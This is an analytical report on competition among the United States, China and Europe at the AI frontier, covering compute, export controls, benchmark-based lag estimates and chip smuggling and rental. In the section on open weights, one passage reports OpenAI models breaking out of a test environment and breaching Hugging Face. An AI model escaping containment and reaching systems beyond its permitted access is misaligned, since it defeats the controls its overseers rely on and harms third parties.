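# Competition for the AI Frontier between the United States, China and Europe, and the Cyber and Military Stakes of Falling Behind

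## The AI frontier and the three competitors

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write text, produce computer code, analyse images and answer scientific questions, whereas older AI systems each did one job. American companies build the strongest frontier models, Chinese companies are some months behind, and Europeans use these models much more than they build them. Governments care who is ahead because a model that reads and writes code well can also look for ways to break into other people's computers, and because armies have begun to adopt the same technology.

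The definition moves with the technology, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago may be quite ordinary now. Lawmakers want a more stable definition, and laws most commonly define frontier models by the number of computing operations used to train them, according to Third Way, an American think tank. That number is easy to count, but it can be a poor guide to the capabilities people worry about. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than its earlier GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores higher on a range of tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 independent experts. Capability is therefore the better measure for judging a race, and training computation is a rough proxy for it.

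### How developers make a model and run it

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, or weight. In pre-training, the first big stage, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images and audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

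Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge but little direction. Post-training then gives it direction. Developers train the model further on examples from a chosen field, or they use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Sometimes people judge the outputs. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer by itself, which is one reason models have improved so fast in those subjects.

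Using a finished model, which is called inference, also requires computation. Many current models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and more computation at this stage produces better answers. The same model can therefore perform better or worse depending on how many chips its owner can spare.

An AI agent is a model with software that gives it tools (a web browser, a memory, control of a computer) and lets it plan and act over many steps with little supervision. Breaking into a company network and defending one both take many steps, so the cyber stakes rose as agents improved.

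All of this consumes compute, meaning processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres. Developers spend so heavily on it because they have found that multiplying training compute by ten improves performance by a roughly predictable amount, a pattern they call scaling laws. This has held across a millionfold range of model sizes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but it is a pattern in past data and could break. Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that many leaders of the big laboratories expect the pattern to continue, while other researchers doubt that it leads to machines that surpass people at everything.

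Training compute for frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the American research group Epoch AI. Training costs rose more slowly, by 3.5 times a year. Better chips account for much of the difference. Since 2023, AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year, and 3.5 times 1.49 is about 5.2. The periods do not match exactly, so this is only a plausibility check. A developer who cannot buy the newest chips loses that yearly gain in performance per dollar and has to make up for it with money, electricity or ingenuity.

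Time is the other constraint. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes use, takes around two years to build. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip used as a unit for measuring such capacity. A government that decided this month to match it would have to wait until about the end of 2028.

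The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year, a wide range that shows how hard this progress is to measure. Followers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### Closed models, open weights and export controls

After training a model, a developer must decide whether to release its weights, the parameters learned in training. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can charge for each use, watch for abuse and switch the service off. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot recall it afterwards, and users can more easily remove its safeguards and use it unmonitored.

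Those dangers are real, but they are occasionally useful too. Alina Polyakova, who heads the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, describes an awkward case from 2026 in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. The cleanup required a capable model with relaxed safety limits, and the one that worked was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai.

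Open weights also matter to a country that worries about being cut off from foreign models. It can keep using a downloaded copy regardless of what a foreign government later decides, as long as it has enough compute.

Export controls are government rules that limit which foreigners may receive a technology. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the controls that set the terms of the present competition. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes the new licence requirements, which covered advanced computing chips sent to China, anything destined for a Chinese supercomputer, and equipment that Chinese factories would use to make advanced chips. Licences for Chinese-owned factories above certain technical thresholds faced a "presumption of denial". The rule also restricted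 Americans from helping such factories without a licence. The bureau gave a military reason for the controls, arguing that China used these chips for weapons development, faster battlefield decisions and autonomous systems.

That rule controlled an input to AI development, but in June 2026 the US government went further and ordered Anthropic, a leading American developer, to suspend foreigners' access to finished models.

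A first mover is the first country or firm to have a technology, and a late mover acquires it afterwards. The gap between them can be short. OpenAI released the first models trained to reason in long chains of steps in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later, in January 2025. A lag is the time between a leader's model reaching a level of capability and a follower's model reaching the same level, so the time between releases is only a rough guide to it.

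### Who is competing

On the American side the competitors are companies. Six of them signed an accord on AI safety with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI train large models, and Nvidia designs the chips that most of the industry runs on. The accord calls for internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards, but it creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other," according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

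The American lead is mainly the lead of a few firms. The government can steer these firms, buy from them and restrict whom they serve, but it does not own them, and they hold most of the knowledge about what their models can do. Segal even describes the firms as rivals to states in power and reach.

The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi), MiniMax and Z.ai. They mostly release open weights and charge low prices. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens (word fragments), against $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, a September 2026 opinion piece in The Brussels Times. The piece also reports that American models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, fell from 70% to around 30% in a year.

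Popularity has not brought in much money, though. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Chinese firms give their models' weights away partly because they and the Chinese state are trying to win something slightly different. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the United States is betting that the most capable model brings an irreversible strategic advantage, while China is betting that cheap models, spread quickly through factories, public services and foreign markets, will matter more in the end. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's different direction to constraints on its industry as well as Beijing's priorities. This does not mean that Beijing has given up on the frontier. A 2017 government plan set the goal of making China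 the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

Europe here means the European Union and the United Kingdom, and counting it as a competitor needs some justification. JPMorganChase calls the competition "fundamentally a two-country race", which is hard to dispute on model-building alone. Polyakova finds no European model near the top of the rankings and puts Mistral, the French company that is the EU's best-known developer, in the middle tier at best.

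The EU does have a large market and the power to write rules for it, above all the AI Act, which foreign developers must follow to sell there. Britain left the EU before that law existed and has its own, lighter rules. Its AI Security Institute, a government body with few equals, tests frontier models, including American ones.

Britain's other asset, Google DeepMind, is harder to classify. It is one of the world's largest AI laboratories and has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company. For British researchers and tax authorities, it is a European laboratory, but its owner's government probably matters more than its location in determining who may use its models. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) points out that the June 2026 order covered even foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff.

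### Three ways of being behind

People who say that a country is "behind in AI" can mean that it does not build frontier models, that it cannot get access to them, or that it does little with them. Countries are behind in one sense but not another more often than one would expect.

France is behind in building AI but well ahead in using it. In the first quarter of 2026, 47.8% of its people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The United States, which builds the best models, ranked 21st with 31.3%, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The United Arab Emirates ranked first with 70.1%, and the world figure was 17.8%.

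These numbers need some care because Microsoft extrapolates them from anonymised data on its own products, correcting for device share, internet access and population. It also counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who runs agents all day. Survey data do not contradict these estimates. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) finds that in 2025 a third of the people surveyed in the EU, and 48% in Denmark, had used generative AI in the previous three months.

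Access is separate from both. The Swedish company Lovable, which lets people build websites and apps by chatting with an AI, is one of Europe's great successes in putting AI to use, with a valuation of $6.6 billion. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) explain in *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access* that Lovable sends its customers' prompts to models from Anthropic and Google. Such a firm has the same tools as a competitor in San Francisco only as long as its suppliers and their government allow it. The order of June 2026 changed Europe's access between a Friday and the following Monday, while its engineers remained as skilled and its laboratories as far behind as before.

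Lagging in the use of AI can also mean something quite different for an army than for an office. Ukraine builds no frontier models, but Polyakova counts it as the world's fastest adopter of battlefield AI and credits AI guidance with raising the success rate of its drone strikes from as low as 20% to as high as 80%. The software that steers a drone through radio jamming is presumably far smaller than a frontier model, so a country might get a good deal of military value from AI without being anywhere near the frontier.

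### From national choices to lasting advantage

The case for worrying about the frontier depends on four linked claims. Nations make choices about chips, money, rules and risk. Those choices give some country a lead in building models. The lead brings cyber and military capability, and it lasts long enough for that capability to matter.

JPMorganChase describes a similar system, in which finance funds the laboratories, energy powers the chips, chips train the models, and the models supply "dual-use" (civilian and military) capability. Its version also has loops, because economic growth from AI adds to the capital available for the next round of investment, so an early lead could in principle reinforce itself.

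Each link can fail separately. The lead might owe more to where the big technology companies happened to grow up than to anything a government chose. A better model might add little to an army that cannot absorb it. A lead of a few months might matter a great deal in cyber operations, where one newly found flaw can open thousands of systems at once, but very little in shipbuilding. The American and Chinese bets differ mainly on the last two links. Many in Washington expect a lead at the frontier to turn into power quickly and to last, while Beijing is acting as though the advantage from using AI broadly will last longer. According to Kaltheuner and Saari, European policy has bet that the opportunity lies in building useful products on top of other people's models. That bet depends on Europe keeping access to those models.

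### Timeline

- 7 October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security restricts exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, which shows a far narrower US–China gap than many had assumed, in JPMorganChase's judgement.
- July 2025: the White House publishes its AI Action Plan, which puts faster frontier development first.
- April 2026: Anthropic's Mythos model draws wide attention for finding software flaws that human experts had missed.
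- 12 June 2026: the US government orders a halt to foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models.
- 2 August 2026: further parts of the EU's AI Act take effect, mainly, on Polyakova's reading, rules on labelling AI-generated content.
- September 2026: Xi Jinping visits Washington, and the two governments agree on an "incident line" for AI emergencies.
- 29 September 2026: President Trump and the heads of six American companies sign the voluntary safety accord.

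## How far apart the United States, China and Europe are

The best public Chinese model trails the best American one by roughly three to six months, and the best European model trails the American one by about a year. Few people dispute that order, but estimates of the gap between the United States and China published in 2026 range from two months to nine. Much of that variation comes from how people measure the gap.

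### How to compute a lag

A follower model's lag behind the leaders can be calculated as D − T, where D is the follower's release date and T is the first date on which any leading model had matched or beaten its score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this formula to compare open-weight models with closed ones.

The best-known example of 2026 is DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 23 April 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body for AI, found that it performed about as well on a set of benchmarks as OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025 (CAISI, 2026). The two releases were 259 days apart, or eight and a half months, and CAISI puts the gap at "about 8 months".

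Estimates of how far a Chinese model trails American ones depend on the method, because its score seldom exactly matches an American model's. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles by merging results from many benchmarks into one scale, gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, a score of 151.6. That is slightly above GPT-5, at 150.0, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, at 153.5. Kimi K2.6 came out five months after Gemini 3 Pro and almost eight and a half months after GPT-5. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores and finding when it passed 151.6 gives a lag of just under seven months. All three methods are defensible, but the method is rarely given in headlines.

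The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. Epoch AI reports that the frontier on this index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so the interval covers about nine months of progress. Part of the uncertainty is presumably common to every model on the index, which would make comparisons between two models more precise, but a lag stated in days still deserves some scepticism.

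A lag also measures how long ago the leader reached the level its rival has now. By yaroslavvb's figures, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4, an American model then 3.4 months old. The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, already had 60, and the 3.4-month lag does not estimate how long Z.ai would need to catch it.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

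CAISI took its method, item response theory, from exam design. If students sit papers with different questions, a statistical model can still rank them by estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model has one ability number, θ, each task has one difficulty number, δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

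p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties from the record of successes and failures, then restates the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on the same day, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 13, so on a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

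CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It weighted the fields equally, and the benchmarks equally within each field. The shares below follow from these weights.

| Field | Benchmark | Share of weight | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 20% | 71% | 32% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 20% | 79% | 46% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 10% | 78% | 44% |
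| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 10% | 81% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 10% | 79% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 10% | 96% | 90% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 7% | 100% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 7% | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 7% | 99% | 96% |

V4 Pro is within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six benchmarks and more than thirty points behind on the other three, which carry half the weight. So the eight-month figure depends heavily on whether those three are fair.

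Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of their newsletter on open models, question CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro. CAISI ran the model on only part of the hacking benchmark CTF-Archive-Diamond and used a statistical model to estimate the rest. PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a software tool in another programming language, is CAISI's own private benchmark, so outsiders cannot check it. CAISI also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. Brand and Lambert's broader objection is that CAISI gave every model the same plain software and a fixed budget of tokens. Developers train their models to work inside particular coding tools, so a model tested outside its usual tool may look worse than it is. Brand, however, believes that open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

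In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also question the statistics. They point out that the standard tools were built for human exams, while AI benchmarks have far fewer test-takers and far more questions, and the test-takers' abilities may cluster together. CAISI's trend chart, for example, is based on 35 models.

In CAISI's favour, it committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty installation. Private tests are also useful because developers can train on public ones, deliberately or not. The pattern also appeared before PortBench. When CAISI (2025) tested an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the model scored within about three points of GPT-5 on GPQA's science questions but got 40% against GPT-5's 73.5% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark.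 Chinese models seem to be closer to American ones on exam questions than on long practical tasks. Eight months is therefore a believable lag for practical tasks but probably too long for exams.

Other estimates of V4 Pro's lag are shorter. CAISI notes that on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looks level with American models about two months old. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reports that DeepSeek's own technical paper put the model three to six months behind, but says it felt further behind than that. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute placed V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 level with closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Neither end of the range comes from a disinterested party, because DeepSeek wants customers and CAISI is part of the department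 that restricts chip exports to China.

### The Epoch and Artificial Analysis indices

The Epoch index also uses item response theory, but over a different set of benchmarks. On its scale, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The lag is shorter for open-weight models. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared them with closed models from January 2026 onwards and found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points. Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months in October 2025. The leading open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, so the four-month and seven-month figures probably differ mainly because they cover different periods.

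At 14 points a year, the 8-point gap equals nearly seven months of progress, which is longer than the four-month lag. The point gap is measured to the current leader, while the lag is measured back to the first closed model that the follower matched. When an American company releases a big improvement, the point gap widens immediately but the lag does not change, which would explain at least some of the mismatch.

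Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes the other widely used scale. Its Intelligence Index combines ten evaluations, including office work, programming, hard exam questions and a check on how often a model makes things up. At the end of April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put V4 Pro at 52 and GPT-5.5 at 60. This 8-point gap is unrelated to Epoch's 8 points or CAISI's eight months.

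The company also changes the tests in its index from time to time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in June, but its stronger successor, Fable 5.1, stood at 53 after a revision in September, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports. The score was lower because the tests had got harder. They have to get harder as models improve: according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, the benchmarks that defined the state of the art in mid-2023 included simple multiple-choice questions. Because versions of the index differ in difficulty, comparing point gaps between them can't show whether China is gaining or slipping.

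### How a 2.7% gap fits with an eight-month lag

In April 2026 Stanford University's AI Index reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, which Caixin Global (2026) presented as near parity. CAISI published its eight-month figure on 1 May. Both can be right, because the Stanford figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 had an Arena rating of 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464 (The Next Web, *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap*, 2026). The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the lower rating.

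The 2.7% figure means very little because Arena ratings, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary starting level, and only the differences between them matter. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any prediction. A 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The Next Web also contrasts the 2.7% with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those older figures are differences in benchmark scores, so the comparison exaggerates how quickly the gap closed.

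CAISI's scale follows the same chess-like convention, and on it the same Claude Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 199 points, or odds of about three to one. The comparison is rough because the Chinese model is different, but the bigger difference is in what the two scales measure. Most questions that people type into a chat window are easy enough for either model, so votes on them probably depend on style and presentation. CAISI's benchmarks contain many tasks that V4 Pro fails.

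Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, shows both effects. It ranked first on Arena's board for web-page design with a score of 1,679, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, it solved about 39% when some American models were close to 90%. A single ability number can't describe such a model very well, which is also a problem for item response theory as CAISI uses it.

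### Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and the autumn of 2026

Kimi K3 was the high point of the Chinese pursuit that summer. On the Artificial Analysis index it came within three points of Claude Fable 5, at $0.94 per task against $2.75, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Interconnects' *Kimi K3* judged it the closest an open model had come to the frontier since DeepSeek R1. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

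The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less impressed, and his *On Kimi K3* puts the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. Moonshot's scores came from running K3 at maximum effort, and it probably does better on benchmarks than in practical work. A preliminary, unofficial Epoch score also put K3 exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so it may reflect steady progress rather than a leap. The gap was plainer in cybersecurity, where the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 "significantly below" the leading American models.

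By September the middle estimate of the gap was still about four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months by fitting data from METR, a research non-profit that rates models by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that they can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models, but its figure agrees with Epoch AI's.

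Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, when it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Six weeks later, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put its lag at three months, using Artificial Analysis's separate Progress Index, which keeps models from different years comparable. K3.1 Pro scores 337 on that index, a level the American model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The three-month figure counts the 93 days from then to 3 December. The lag is 64 days if counted to 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, and 52 days if counted to the October launch.

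All three figures describe the same model. The 64-day and 52-day figures measure lag as the difference between release dates, while the 93-day figure grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. *EconoTimes' Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level (2026)* wrongly presents 93 days as the time Moonshot took to catch up. Raschka puts the lag at 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek R1 when their weights came out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed the closed frontier by 177 days on 3 December, so the United States is behind China in this one category.

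The gap between American and Chinese models then widened. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and K3.1 Pro 47, an 18-point gap, whereas K3 was 3 points behind in July. EconoTimes puts the gap at 11 to 12 points, which is inconsistent with those scores. The gap widened partly because the leading American companies released stronger models and partly because Artificial Analysis changed its tests, adding some on which Chinese models do slightly worse. The change in tests is not evidence about China's progress since October.

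The nine-month figure comes from the same article's forecast that Chinese models "might" fall up to nine months behind if tighter rules on renting chips and new defences against distillation slow their developers down. The article gives no calculation for this figure. In support, it cites Epoch AI's measured lag of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but that measurement comes from cybersecurity tests. For general capability, the best evidence in early December is a lag of about three months by Raschka's measure, with four to six months a fair range for anyone who distrusts public benchmarks.

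### Where Europe stands

Only one European model is among the world's 64 best language models, according to *Tech race*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank. That model, Mistral's Large 4, was released in October 2026 and has capabilities similar to GPT-5's. ECFR calls this roughly a year behind, but the time between the two models' releases is about fourteen months.

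Europe is much further behind China than China is behind the United States. Mistral Large 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in the same month. Kimi matched an American model that was seven weeks old, while Mistral's model matched one from the summer of the previous year. The two comparisons use different measures, but the difference is so large that it would probably remain under another method.

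Europe's distance from the frontier depends partly on whether Google DeepMind counts as British. Epoch AI's table lists DeepMind's models as American. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, the model outscored GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two weeks earlier. Counting DeepMind as British, despite its American owner, would put Europe at or very near the frontier at that time.

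### What public measures leave out

The indices test models through their developers' services or on large rented machines. Few people who download an open-weight model can run it that way. Kimi K3 is about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it needs 64 or more AI chips. In September, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A small company or ministry that wants to run its own copy is therefore further behind in practice than the published lag suggests.

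The most important omission is models that nobody outside the company can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI's table lists a Google DeepMind system marked "Unreleased" without a score. The effect on the lag depends on how long each side holds its models back. If an American company keeps a finished model for ten weeks before release and a Chinese company keeps one for two, the true lag is eight weeks longer than the public one. Equal delays would cancel out, and longer Chinese delays would mean the public figure overstates the American lead. Outsiders do not know how long companies hold models back, so they cannot correct the public figure.

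thezvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The data cover only OpenAI, so they can show how quickly it is progressing but not how it ranks against Moonshot or Mistral.

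## Chips, money and willingness to lose it

The American lead of a few months in models rests on a much larger lead in chips. The United States controls about 75% of the world's frontier AI compute, China about 15% and the European Union less than 5%, according to *The AI Weekly* (2026), a research note from the bank MUFG that uses Epoch AI and Federal Reserve data. A developer also needs money, electricity, data and skilled people, but a country with plenty of all four can still fall behind if it lacks chips.

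### Five inputs in three places

Other estimates of China's compute are lower. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* tracks chips through customs records and finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Neither figure for China includes chips that are in Malaysia, owned by a Malaysian company and used by a Chinese laboratory, so both probably understate what Chinese developers can use.

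The gap in money is at least as wide. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) will spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related items in 2026, against $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI. This 23-to-one ratio somewhat overstates the American lead because Chinese start-ups also get money from state funds. Goldman's list includes no European companies. The EU spent $612 billion on all research and development (R&D) in 2024, while China and the United States each spent about $1 trillion. According to ECFR, EU companies also tend to spend their R&D money on established industries such as cars.

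China is ahead on electricity. It generates about twice as much as the United States, and in 2024 it added more than 400 gigawatts of net generating capacity, over ten times the American addition. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Senate testimony from Anthropic's head of national security, puts China's spare capacity at 80% to 100% above what it needs, while American regional grids typically keep 15%. Europe is worse placed than either, with an energy shock among the troubles that Soumaya Keynes lists in her column *Where is Europe’s AI boom?*

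More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, but many of them then work in America. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, an AI policy research centre, cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese salaries are about an eighth of those at the leading American laboratories.

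The flow of researchers could still change. More than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's breakthrough never left China to study or work, according to a Stanford analysis reported by TIME, and the United States has put a $100,000 fee on visas for foreign talent. Europe struggles to attract researchers who want tens of thousands of chips for experiments, because few European employers own that many.

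### Which shortage matters where

Qian disputes the American fear that China's electricity, data and engineers would put it ahead of the United States if American companies slowed down. She argues that these are useful only with advanced chips and the memory they depend on, and that China is short of both. Cheap power lets China run less efficient chips, but it cannot make up for a shortage of them, and industry already uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity. The shortage also makes it harder for China to keep talented researchers, because they cannot test their ideas without computing time.

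Qian argues that Chinese and American laboratories pre-train on largely the same Western internet, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and Chinese platforms such as WeChat keep outsiders' software from collecting their text. She also argues that pre-training matters less than it did, citing a SemiAnalysis estimate that its share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while post-training's share rose from about 5% to 55%. Post-training needs specialised data, and China's industry for producing it is young.

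Black-market prices are evidence for her view on chips. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips recently sold for $2.8 million in China, compared with about $600,000 internationally, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Buyers who pay nearly five times the world price lack chips more than money. Chhabra agrees that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", but Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and gains from any rule that holds them back. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that capital also constrains Chinese AI. He is probably right about the start-ups, which earn little, but probably less so about ByteDance or Alibaba.

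American companies can buy all the chips they can pay for, so their limits are electricity and the two years or so it takes to build a large data centre. In the first half of 2026, they bought almost four-fifths of the world's data-centre AI chips. European firms can also buy Nvidia's chips lawfully, but they bought few because Europe's investors and companies have chosen to spend little. China's shortage comes largely from American export controls.

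### How the chip controls work

American regulators rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and the newer B200 has 36,000. Sellers need a licence to export chips above certain limits to China.

Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, and Nvidia responded by designing a weaker chip for China, the H20. Washington restricted the H20 too in April 2025 and relented in July, but Beijing then restricted its import. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules for somewhat stronger chips, including Nvidia's H200, by replacing the presumption that license applications would be denied with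 case-by-case review. One condition in the Federal Register text is that a seller may ship to China no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned against selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, estimating that three million of them would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to Chinese customers in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

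### Smuggling, renting and foreign factories

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had three other ways to get computing power. The first was smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country. The estimate draws on two methods. Adding up the chips that indictments and journalists say went missing, then allowing for undetected cases, gave about 530,000. Multiplying the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each seemed to handle gave about 700,000.

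Nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI allowed for 10% to 80%, so its estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The trade statistics also look suspicious. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

The second route was to rent chips. American rules from October 2023 stopped chip sales to Chinese-owned companies in third countries but did not expressly stop those companies from renting chips there. Data centres for Chinese customers then sprang up in South-East Asia, above all in the Malaysian state of Johor. By November 2026 rented machines supplied roughly a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of the part that can train the most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. That third equals about 1.2 million H100s. The Institute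 for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a similar figure of about 1 million rented out of 4.6 million in all, as the Russian site ServerNews reported in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

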